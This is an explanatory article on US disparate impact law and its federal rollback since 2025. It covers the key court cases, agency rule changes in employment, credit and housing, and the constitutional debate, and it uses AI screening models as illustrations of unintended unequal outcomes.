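# Disparate impact law under challenge and the testing of AI systems for unequal outcomes

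## What is disparate impact, and how does it differ from intentional discrimination?

Disparate impact is a rule in United States anti-discrimination law. It can make a practice that is neutral on its face unlawful if the practice harms one protected group more than another without sufficient justification, even without proof of intent. Members of a protected group share a trait named in the law, such as race, sex, religion, national origin or age. The rule began in employment with a 1971 Supreme Court decision and spread to housing, credit and other fields. It matters for AI because employers, lenders and landlords now use AI systems to sort people, and those systems can produce unequal results that no one planned. Since April 2025 the federal government has been withdrawing from the rule, but private plaintiffs and several states still use it.

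Disparate treatment, the more familiar theory, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. In *Anti-discrimination Law under the Second Trump Administration Part 2*, Juffras gives the clear example of an employer who announces that he doesn't like women in the workplace and will hire a man.

Cases involving AI systems are rarely so plain. Suppose an employer screens job applications with a model trained on the firm's past hiring decisions, and the developer has removed race from the data. The model passes 200 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants on to interview, so the selection rates (the share of each group's applicants who get the favourable outcome) are 40% and 20%. The model may have learned to mark people down for certain postcodes, which are a proxy for race because they carry information about it.

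To win a disparate treatment claim, the rejected applicants need evidence that someone acted because of race. An employer can discriminate intentionally even after removing race from the data, for example if a manager chose the postcode input to keep Black applicants out. But if nobody at the firm wanted the gap or knew about it, the claim is weak, at least under the usual case law on intent. For a disparate impact claim, the applicants can start from the gap between 40% and 20%, and the next question is whether the screening is related to the job.

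The remedies differ too. The *Civil Rights Act of 1991* lets victims of intentional job discrimination recover compensatory and punitive damages, with caps from $50,000 to $300,000 depending on the employer's size, but expressly excludes disparate impact cases. A plaintiff who wins a disparate impact case can get back pay and a court order against the practice. The defenses also differ, because an employer cannot justify intentional discrimination as a business necessity.

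### Griggs v. Duke Power

*Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* banned job discrimination in two main clauses. Section 703(a)(1) covers hiring, firing and pay. Section 703(a)(2) forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers in any way that would "tend to deprive" a person of opportunities "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Neither clause defines discrimination, and the question of neutral job requirements did not reach the Supreme Court until *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

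Duke Power ran a generating station at Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 the company openly confined Black workers to Labor, one of five departments, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. It had required a high school diploma for the better departments since 1955. When it ended the racial restriction, it also required a diploma to transfer out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new hires outside Labor. A few months later it let existing staff without diplomas qualify for transfer by passing two tests, in general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

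The lower courts found no discriminatory purpose behind Duke Power's diploma and test rules. The company had applied them to white and Black workers alike, and it paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees finishing high school. The appeals court ruled for the company because of that finding.

The Supreme Court reversed with no dissent, leaving the finding on intent in place. Chief Justice Burger cited the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. He also cited another case in which 58% of white candidates but only 6% of Black candidates passed a battery that included the two tests Duke Power used. Neither figure describes Duke Power's own applicants, and a court today would expect evidence more specific to the employer. The company's only support for the requirements was a vice president's testimony that they would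 generally improve the workforce. Nobody had studied whether the requirements predicted performance, and white employees hired before 1955 without diplomas were doing the work well and winning promotions.

Burger wrote that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure ability to do the job. He called business necessity the touchstone. He also made clear that employers need not prefer the less qualified and may use any test that measures "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract."

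Whether the words of Title VII support disparate impact liability has long been disputed. Morenoff (2026) objects that the Court relied on a single provision, section 703(a)(2), and cited it in a footnote without explanation. He is right about the footnote, though much of the opinion argues from a different subsection, on ability tests. Section 703(a)(2) is itself hard to interpret because "tend to deprive" refers to effects, while critics read "because of" as referring to motive. The legislative record also supports both sides. Two senators who managed the bill had assured colleagues that an employer could "set his qualifications as high as he likes". Burger answered with a later memorandum from the same two, which referred to *applicable* job qualifications.

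Readers also disagree about whether *Griggs* was really a case about hidden intent. Bains, a civil rights lawyer writing for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, notes that the employer introduced the diploma rule a year after the Supreme Court declared school segregation unlawful, and the tests on the day the new Act took effect. One could read that history as evidence of intent that the plaintiffs could not prove, and the impact rule as a way to catch it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes this view in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), and would confine liability to practices that suggest likely intentional discrimination. Burger gave a broader explanation, writing that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation." The two readings give opposite answers on liability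 for a model that learned its behaviour from data, with no hidden motive behind it.

### The three steps of a claim

Congress wrote the impact rule into the text of Title VII in 1991, after the Supreme Court had narrowed it in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). At the Alaskan salmon canneries in that case, Filipino and Alaska Native workers filled most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, while white workers held most of the other jobs, nearly all of which paid better. The two groups slept and ate in separate buildings. The cannery workers blamed the division of jobs on practices such as nepotism, separate hiring channels and a preference for rehiring past staff. The Court ruled against them 5–4, on grounds that still shape every stage of a claim.

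**The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.** The cannery workers pointed out that 52% of cannery workers at one site were nonwhite, compared with 15% to 17% of new hires in office and medical jobs. The Court rejected this comparison because few cannery workers were candidates for jobs as accountants or doctors. The right baseline is generally the qualified people in the relevant labour market, or the qualified applicants. The workers would also have to trace the gap to specific hiring practices, one by one, which Justice Blackmun, in dissent, thought impossible on the facts.

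Congress kept the requirement that plaintiffs identify a particular practice, but if a plaintiff shows that the parts of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. The requirement is easier to meet for the AI screener than it was in the canneries, because the model is itself an identifiable step, and a plaintiff who cannot separate its inputs can invoke the exception. The Court had already held in 1982 that an employer cannot use racial balance in the final result as a defence if one step in the process screens a group out. To decide whether a gap is large enough, courts typically look for one with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, Bains reports. Federal agencies also use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that compares selection rates.

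**The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.** Under *Wards Cove*, the employer had only to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the plaintiff then had to persuade the judge that the reason failed. Congress overturned that rule in 1991 by requiring the employer to "demonstrate" the justification, which it defined as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. The employer therefore loses at this step if the evidence on the AI screener is evenly balanced.

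The statute does not define how much necessity an employer must prove. *Griggs* used both "business necessity" and the milder "manifest relationship to the employment". The test in *Wards Cove* was whether a practice "serves, in a significant way" the employer's legitimate goals, and the practice did not have to be essential. Congress declared that it was restoring the concept as it stood before *Wards Cove*, but did not say what that was, and barred courts from consulting any legislative history on the point except one short memorandum. The Office of Legal Counsel now argues that a practice passes if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. This standard is lower than the one in *Wards Cove*, which is hard to reconcile with an Act whose findings state that *Wards Cove* weakened civil rights protection.

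**The plaintiff shows an alternative that the employer refused to adopt.** Even a justified practice is unlawful if the employer refuses an alternative that would serve its need with a smaller disparity. For the screener, this might be a second model, trained without postcodes, that predicts job performance about as well. *Wards Cove* required the alternative to be "equally effective", taking cost into account. Congress responded by restoring the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the decision. The Office of Legal Counsel nonetheless inserts "equally effective" in brackets when it quotes the statute. That reading has some support, because four justices had used similar language in 1988, but the older majority rule required only that the alternative "also serve the employer's legitimate interest".

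The 1991 Act bars employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, or setting different cut-offs for different groups. So the firm with the 40% and 20% selection rates cannot fix the disparity by lowering the pass mark for Black applicants. It has to change what the screener measures or how it measures it, or else defend the screener as it is.

### Where the rule comes from in each field

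Employment is the only one of the five fields below in which Congress spelled out the steps of an impact claim. In housing, the Supreme Court accepted the theory in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), interpreting a statute whose wording, Juffras notes, resembles Title VII. The age discrimination statute repeats the language of section 703(a)(2), with age in place of race. The theory has a weaker legal basis in credit. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* lists equal credit law among the fields that have recognised the theory, but the credit statute has no clause on effects.

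| Field | Statute | Source of the impact rule | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII (1964) | Court reading in *Griggs*; statute text since 1991 | Congress, or a court ruling that the text is unconstitutional |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act (1968) | Court reading, 2015 | Congress, or the Supreme Court by changing its reading |
| Age discrimination in employment | Age Discrimination in Employment Act (1967) | Court reading of wording shared with Title VII | Congress, or the Supreme Court by changing its reading |
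| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974) | Grew out of agency regulation and lower-court readings | The agency for its regulation; the courts for their readings |
| Federally funded programmes | Title VI (1964) | Agency regulations only | The agency that issued them |

Lists of "disparate impact statutes" often blur these differences. Bains includes Title VI and the Rehabilitation Act, which covers disability. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* treats it as unsettled whether the Rehabilitation Act supports impact claims, and puts Title VI among the statutes that do not. Both positions on Title VI have some basis, because the impact rule is in the regulations and not in the statute. By contrast, Congress expressly barred impact claims under its law on genetic information.

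The last column of the table matters in practice because an agency can repeal a regulation it wrote but not a statute such as section 703(k) of Title VII. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* describes how the Justice Department repealed the impact provisions of its own Title VI rules in December 2025. A president can tell agencies to stop bringing impact cases under Title VII, but rejected applicants can still sue, and judges still have to apply the statute.

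The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private parties cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations issued under Title VI. Alabama had made English its official language in 1990, and its public safety department, which took federal money, then offered the driving licence examination only in English. Martha Sandoval sued on behalf of people who could not take it, relying on a Justice Department regulation against methods that "have the effect" of discriminating by national origin. She won in both lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed.

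The Supreme Court reversed, 5–4, without considering whether the policy had that effect. Justice Scalia wrote that section 601 of Title VI, which individuals may enforce in court, bars only intentional discrimination. The regulations, issued under section 602, forbid conduct that section 601 permits, so he reasoned that the right to sue under 601 does not cover them. Only Congress can create a new right to sue, and Scalia wrote that "Agencies may play the sorcerer's apprentice" but not the sorcerer (quoted in Education Week, 2001). Section 602 instead lets an agency cut off funds after it gives notice, seeks voluntary compliance and reports to Congress. Justice Stevens replied in dissent that the Court had allowed an almost identical suit over language 27 years earlier, and that lower courts had relied on that decision ever since.

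The majority assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid, so they stayed in force, but only the funding agencies could enforce them. Suppose a hospital that takes federal money uses an AI system to decide which patients get extra care, and the system passes over Black patients who are just as sick as the patients it selects. Those Black patients cannot sue under the Title VI impact regulations. They can ask the agency that funds the hospital to act, but this helps only if the agency still has such a regulation and is willing to enforce it.

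## What has the federal government stopped enforcing since April 2025?

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies have since repealed regulations, closed cases and withdrawn guidance. The statutes have not changed, so each measure matters less where people outside the government can still sue.

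### What the order does and what it cannot do

Trump told all agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing any statute or regulation to the extent that it includes disparate impact liability. His first example is the section of Title VII to which Congress added the disparate impact rule in 1991.

He also gave the Attorney General and the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, 45 days to review every pending investigation and lawsuit that relied on disparate impact. The housing, consumer finance and trade agencies had the same time to review their own cases. All agencies had 90 days to review consent judgments and permanent injunctions, which meant reopening cases the government had already settled or won. The Attorney General also had to begin repealing the impact provisions in every agency's Title VI regulations and consider whether federal law overrides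 state impact laws.

The order cannot override a statute, and its closing section requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so an employer under investigation could not use it to make the EEOC drop the case.

Trump's main objection was constitutional. He argued that the rule pushes employers to take account of race, an argument the Justice Department developed in June 2026. He also described the rule as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination in certain circumstances where outcomes differ. That description overstates the rule's effect, as the cannery workers' defeat in *Wards Cove* suggests.

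The agencies have carried out the policy by several different means, and some of the measures are still only proposals.

| Date | Change | Kind of change | Can private parties still bring impact claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stops examining banks for disparate impact | Supervision policy | Yes for mortgages; disputed for other credit |
| September 2025 | The EEOC moves to close charges that allege only disparate impact | Enforcement policy | Yes |
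| 10 December 2025 | The Justice Department deletes the impact provisions of its Title VI rules | Regulation repealed | No, since *Sandoval* in 2001 |
| 14 January 2026 | The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposes to repeal its impact rule | Proposal | Yes |
| 22 April 2026, effective 21 July | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removes disparate impact from its credit rule | Regulation repealed | Disputed |
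| 6 July 2026 | The EEOC rescinds its affirmative action guidelines | Guidance withdrawn | Yes |
| 23 July 2026 | The Education Department amends its Title VI rules | Regulation repealed | No, since *Sandoval* |
| 7 August 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ends impact enforcement | Enforcement policy | Disputed |
| October 2026 | The EEOC sends a proposal to rescind its 1978 hiring guidelines to the White House | Proposal | Yes |

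### Federally funded programmes

The main provision the Justice Department deleted, which dated from 1966, barred organisations that take the Department's money from using "criteria or methods of administration" with a discriminatory effect. Martha Sandoval had relied on it in her suit over driving tests. The Department also removed the words "or effect" from a rule on where recipients place their facilities, and deleted a provision on their employment practices. It went further than the order in one respect, deleting a requirement that recipients with a record of discrimination take affirmative action against its effects, although Trump had not revoked the presidential approval for that provision.

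A police force that receives Justice Department grants might use software to decide where to send patrols. Until December 2025, the Department could act against an unjustified racial effect, even an unintended one. It now needs evidence that someone meant to discriminate. Residents have been unable to bring disparate impact claims themselves since *Sandoval*, so nobody can now bring one under these rules.

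Without the change, the government would probably have brought few impact cases. The Department of Justice (2025), in the explanation published with its new rule, called its own impact enforcement since 2001 "minimal and sporadic". It had made about 21,600 awards worth $19.6 billion over four years. It opened just over 100 Title VI investigations and compliance reviews of those funds for the fiscal years 2020 to 2024, and it does not track how many concerned impact alone. These figures don't measure how many recipients changed a practice because of the earlier impact rule.

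The Department used this thin record to argue that few people could have relied on the rule. It added that the executive order had already told agencies to deprioritise enforcement. That second point is circular, because the government cited its own decision to stop enforcing the rule as evidence that few people relied on it.

Under the new rule, recipients should still keep racial and ethnic data on who benefits from their programmes and make it available to the Department. The Department acknowledged that measuring unequal effects can help uncover subtle intentional discrimination, and wrote that it and private litigants may still use such data as evidence of intent. But it decided that the costs of liability for impact alone outweighed the benefits, and it rejected a narrower version limited to certain education or housing cases.

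The rule took effect on the day of publication, with no public comment. Agencies normally have to invite comments before changing a regulation, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about grants and contracts, and the Department relied on that exemption. If courts accept that use of the exemption, a later administration could restore the impact provisions just as quickly, although the Supreme Court left doubts about their validity unresolved in *Sandoval*.

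Other agencies have followed. The Education Department amended its Title VI regulations on 23 July 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update* (2026). In a statement published by the National Center for Youth Law (2026), civil rights groups called it "indefensible" to make the change without allowing comment. The employment law firm Ogletree also lists rescissions at the departments of Transportation, Agriculture, Labor and the Interior.

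Each agency has to amend its own regulations, so the Justice Department's repeal did not directly change the duties of the hospital whose AI system passes over Black patients. Hospitals generally answer to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose predecessor issued the original Title VI regulation in 1964. But Trump's instruction to deprioritise disparate impact enforcement also covers that department, so it is unlikely to act on a complaint from those patients even where the regulation survives.

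### Consumer and business credit

Regulatory change has left the law most uncertain in credit. The CFPB's Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had recognised disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test". It now states that "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

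The Bureau kept lenders liable for neutral criteria that they design or apply as proxies to intentionally favour or disadvantage a group. A lender who feeds postcodes into a credit model to keep out Black borrowers still breaks the rule. But if a model learns the same pattern from old repayment data and nobody intended it, the Bureau holds that the Act does not cover it. The Bureau indicated in response to industry comments that lenders may still monitor their results by demographic group.

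Its legal argument is based on the wording of the credit statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits but has no phrase about effects. The Supreme Court accepted impact claims in housing and age discrimination partly because those statutes have such a phrase, forbidding conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" housing or "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status.

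The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that *Griggs* used the same words, "on the basis of", to describe what Title VII forbids. This is weak support, because the phrase comes from Chief Justice Burger's opinion and the clause of Title VII he was interpreting reads "because of". NCLC's historical argument is stronger. A Senate committee report on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act expressly referred to *Griggs*, and Congress later amended the Act several times without removing the effects test.

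That history may still not be enough. When Congress amended the housing statute, every federal appeals court to rule on the question had already accepted impact claims, and the Supreme Court gave weight to that agreement in the 2015 housing case. Husch Blackwell finds no such agreement on credit. The Sixth Circuit has assumed without deciding that the claims exist, and the D.C. Circuit noted the missing phrase but declined to resolve the question.

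The Bureau's view does not bind the courts either. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so a rejected borrower can still ask a judge to read the Act differently. Lenders may also have a defence, because the Act protects those who comply in good faith with a Bureau rule even if a court later strikes it down.

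The Bureau expects lower compliance costs and less legal exposure for lenders but lacks the data to estimate either, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office. The Bureau also conceded that some consumers may face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Lenders once had to avoid "acts or practices" that would discourage a protected group from applying, which could include how they targeted advertisements. The ban now covers only statements, including images, that a lender knows or should know would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment because of a protected trait. In addition, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which are aimed at people whom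 ordinary lending standards exclude.

A separate rule of 1 May 2026 will make disparities harder to find. Lenders reporting on small business loans will no longer have to supply prices or reasons for denial, according to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. Without that data, outside researchers could count refusals but could not check whether minority-owned firms paid more for similar loans or were turned down for different reasons.

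### The lawsuits over the credit rule

Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. The companies earn part of their income by testing credit models for bias, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). Including them probably helps establish standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, because a firm that sells bias testing can point to lost business.

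The plaintiffs argue that the Bureau misread the Act. They also object to how it made the rule, saying it allowed only 32 days for comments, over a period that included Thanksgiving, answered them inadequately, and did not properly assess costs and benefits. They dispute the acting director's authority to issue the rule too. A win on procedure would be less durable than one on the meaning of the Act, because the Bureau could repeat the process and issue the same text.

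The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the rule during the case, so it took effect on schedule on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that Judge Beryl Howell has scheduled written arguments through 12 January 2027. It predicts an appeal whoever wins, and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well hold that the Act does not cover disparate impact. If so, the suit could end private borrowers' remaining ability to bring disparate impact claims under the Act.

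On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed another suit, in federal court in Massachusetts. They challenge the same three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC is one of the two organisations representing them, so its published criticism of the rule comes from the plaintiffs' lawyers. This case is in a different circuit, which gives the challengers a second chance to win on the law and could produce conflicting rulings. Neither court had issued a reported ruling on the rule by early December 2026.

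### Employment

The EEOC has stopped working on disparate impact claims, though it cannot end them by repealing a regulation because the rule is in Title VII itself. In September 2025 it told its offices to close pending charges that alleged only disparate impact, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025). A charge is the complaint a worker must file with the agency before suing under Title VII. When the agency closes a charge, it sends the worker a notice that opens a 90-day period to sue.

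A worker can still bring a disparate impact claim, but without an EEOC investigation. That is a serious loss for applicants rejected by an AI screener, because each sees only their own rejection, while the selection rates of 40% and 20% are in the employer's files. An EEOC investigator can demand those records before a lawsuit is filed. Private applicants generally have to sue first, with enough evidence to survive a motion to dismiss, and then request the records.

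EEOC Chair Andrea Lucas confirmed the shift on 4 June 2026 in a National Enforcement Plan for fiscal years 2025 to 2029, which replaced the previous administration's plan, according to Gibson Dunn. The agency justified the shift partly by calling intentional discrimination "inherently" more egregious than disparate impact, the National Law Review reports. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only member appointed by a Democratic president, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases of their own. The agency's justification does not really address her objection. A deliberate refusal to hire may be worse than an accidental one, but a single screening model can reject thousands of people at many employers, usually without anyone intending it.

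Lucas also asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's guidance on disparate impact was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel replied on 9 June 2026 that the EEOC's affirmative action guidelines and hiring guidelines were unconstitutional, as Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* explains. Executive agencies treat the Office's opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them. The EEOC rescinded the affirmative action guidelines within a month.

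The hiring guidelines matter more for AI. Four federal agencies issued the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978. They contain the four-fifths rule and the government's standards for validation, the evidence that a test predicts or measures what the employer uses it for. In October 2026 the EEOC asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers would lose an agreed method for checking a screener but would keep their duty under Title VII, because the guidelines never had the force of a statute. Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability* advises employers to keep documenting the business necessity of their tests, since Title VII claims remain viable in court.

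In January 2025, three months before the executive order, the EEOC took its 2023 technical assistance document on software and algorithms in hiring off its website. The document applied the four-fifths rule to AI tools and warned employers that they could be responsible for a tool a vendor had built. It only explained the agency's reading of Title VII, so its removal did not change anyone's legal liability.

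### Trade, banking and housing

The FTC shares enforcement of the credit statute with the CFPB and covers many lenders that are not banks, such as finance companies. It stopped enforcing disparate impact claims on 7 August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The decision did not change the statute, and a future commission could reverse it without the rulemaking that the CFPB would need to restore the effects test.

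Supervisors also examine banks regularly, and an examination can lead a bank to change a lending model without a lawsuit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its fair lending handbook in July 2025 and told examiners to stop looking for it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation removed it from its examination manual later that summer. Both acted well before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, so by then federal examiners had already stopped checking many banks for disparate impact.

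HUD's position is closer to the EEOC's, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. On 14 January 2026, HUD proposed repealing its regulation on how such claims work. If the regulation is repealed, tenants and homebuyers could still sue, but judges would have to rely on the 2015 opinion and later cases for the details.

The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages and home equity loans, so how easily an applicant can bring a disparate impact claim depends on the type of loan. Suppose a bank uses the same AI model to score applicants for mortgages and car loans, and rejects Black applicants more often for both. A rejected mortgage applicant can bring an impact claim under settled federal law, but a rejected car loan applicant must first persuade a federal judge that the CFPB has misread the credit statute, or find a state law that covers the loan.

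## Does avoiding disparate impact force decisions based on race?

Opponents of disparate impact law argue that it causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. Almost every practice affects some groups more than others, they say, so almost any employer or lender could face a claim. In their account, firms avoid claims by tracking the racial make-up of their results and adjusting their decisions to balance it. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and on this view it also forbids a law that pressures private firms to do so.

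The strength of the argument depends on what a firm does about a disparity. Counting how many people of each race passed a screening model is very different from lowering the pass mark for one race, which Title VII already forbids. Most of the legal dispute is about steps in between, such as picking the model with the smaller gap in pass rates.

Since 1976 the Supreme Court has read the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause to bar only intentional discrimination, so a public body does not violate it merely because a policy has unequal effects. When a government treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling reason and use race no more than that reason requires, and few policies pass.

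### Ricci v. DeStefano

Both sides argue from a case about firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. In 2003 the city held exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates, and the ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were all white. The city's civil service board split 2–2 on whether to certify the results, so nobody was promoted. The city said it feared a disparate impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, sued the city for intentional discrimination.

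In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the test results because of race, however good its motives. The firefighters argued that fear of disparate impact liability can never excuse such a decision, or can do so only when the employer is actually violating the disparate impact rule. The city argued that a good-faith belief that it was violating the rule should be enough. Kennedy chose a standard between the two, requiring the employer to have a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it did not act.

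New Haven had no such basis. The gap in its pass rates was large enough to start a claim, but the evidence suggested that the exams were job-related, and the city could not identify an equally valid alternative with a smaller gap. After *Ricci*, an employer cannot throw out test results based only on a statistical gap.

Kennedy also wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. He objected to changing the outcome after candidates had studied for and taken an exam under announced rules. This distinction matters for AI models because firms can compare and revise them before using them to assess applicants.

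The Court did not decide whether the impact rule is constitutional. Justice Scalia, in a concurrence that no other justice joined, wrote that this "merely postpone[d] the evil day". He argued that the rule puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because employers must evaluate the racial outcomes of their policies and then make decisions because of those outcomes. He reasoned that if the federal government may not discriminate by race, it may not require employers to do so either.

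### Does almost every practice have a disparate impact?

The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* contains the fullest recent version of the objection. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. She reported that she had not had to pay.

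Heriot is probably right, but her offer covers a gap of any size, for any of a very large number of groups. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, points out that a plaintiff must show a "significant" or "substantial" disparity before a court will ask for the employer's reasons.

The threshold filters out fewer disparities when an AI system makes the decisions, because statistical significance depends partly on the number of people involved. Suppose a model screens 50,000 white and 50,000 Black applicants and passes 40% of one group and 39% of the other. A gap that size would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, although the adverse impact ratio is close to 0.98. A large firm that compares dozens of groups will also find a few statistically significant gaps by chance. Many AI screeners could therefore face a challenge, though the employer can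 still defend each one at the next step.

The FTC replies that the business necessity defence often gives little protection in practice. It relies mainly on the lawyer Alison Somin, who writes that many cautious employers act as though the defence did not exist. The FTC supports this claim about employers' behaviour with legal commentary and a dissenting opinion but no data.

### Does the threat of liability push employers to use race?

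The FTC also argues that a firm's only reliable protection against disparate impact claims is to balance its results by race and every other protected trait. The Office of Legal Counsel argues something similar, using *Ricci* as its example. New Haven discarded the exam results even though, as it turned out, it probably would not have been liable. The Office concludes that the mere threat of a claim leads employers to discriminate.

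New Haven lost, though, which weakened the incentive to discard results because of a gap. Since 2009 employers who do so have faced suits from the people who would have benefited from those results. In *Ames v. Ohio* (2025) the Supreme Court held that white, male or heterosexual plaintiffs need no more evidence of intentional discrimination than anyone else. Title VII provides that employers need not give any group preferential treatment to correct an imbalance in their workforce. An employer who finds a gap can check whether the practice predicts job performance, which requires no racial preference.

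But checking can be expensive. The Office counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements in the 1978 hiring guidelines for just one kind of validation study. The harder a practice is to defend, the greater the temptation to equalize outcomes across racial groups. The strength of this part of the objection therefore depends on how strictly courts apply the business necessity test.

Former EEOC leaders, including past chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July 2026. They argue that the Office identified no evidence that the established reading of Title VII pressures employers into race-based decisions, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The Office did cite *Ricci*, a real example, but it did not estimate how often employers respond that way. Such an estimate would be hard to make, because an employer who balanced by race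 would have good reason to hide it. In the 2015 housing case, Kennedy observed that impact liability had existed for decades in most federal circuits without "dire consequences".

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues that the worry about quotas makes sense only when people compete for a fixed number of places. If a model underestimates cancer risk in Black patients, a hospital can correct the estimates without making anyone else's worse. In hiring, however, one more interview for one applicant usually means one fewer for another.

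### May the government create that pressure?

The law professor Reva Siegel answers Scalia by distinguishing a law's purpose from its form. Texas guaranteed places at its state university to the top 10% of students at every high school, partly to increase racial diversity, but students qualified by class rank regardless of race. The Supreme Court reviewed the university's admissions twice after *Ricci*, and no justice questioned the guarantee. Siegel argues that disparate impact law similarly aims to prevent unjustified racial effects without requiring employers to select anyone by race. Scalia himself wrote in 1989 that a state may undo the effects of past discrimination by means that do not classify people by race.

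Samuel Bagenstos, another law professor cited there, relies on the housing case. The Fair Housing Act does not expressly mention disparate impact, so justices with serious constitutional doubts could have read the Act to exclude it. The Court accepted impact claims instead, and Bagenstos infers that it rejected the constitutional objection.

That inference goes a little too far, because the Supreme Court (2015) accepted part of the objection in *Inclusive Communities*. Kennedy warned that without adequate safeguards, impact liability could lead firms and governments to adopt quotas, which would raise serious constitutional questions. He therefore set out limits:

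- The plaintiff must trace the disparity to a specific policy, under what he called a "robust causality requirement". A developer's one-off choice of building site may not count as a policy at all.
- Defendants must have leeway to explain the valid interest their policy serves.
- Judges should examine early on whether the plaintiff has a case, and resolve the question promptly.
- Court orders should concentrate on removing the offending practice, and any further measures should be race-neutral where possible.

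Kennedy wrote that housing authorities may pursue diversity with race-neutral tools and that "mere awareness of race" does not doom the effort.

Siegel and Bagenstos both wrote before the Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023 and narrowed the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Louisiana had six congressional districts, one of them majority-Black. A federal judge held in 2022 that this map probably violated section 2 of the Act, which since 1982 has covered rules that result in unequal opportunity to vote. The state drew a second majority-Black district, and another group of voters sued, alleging that the new map sorted people by race. The Supreme Court agreed with them, 6–3, on 29 April 2026. Justice Alito wrote that lower courts had sometimes applied section 2 in a way that forced states to engage in the race-based discrimination that the Constitution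 forbids. He read section 2 as imposing liability only when circumstances support "a strong inference" of intentional discrimination.

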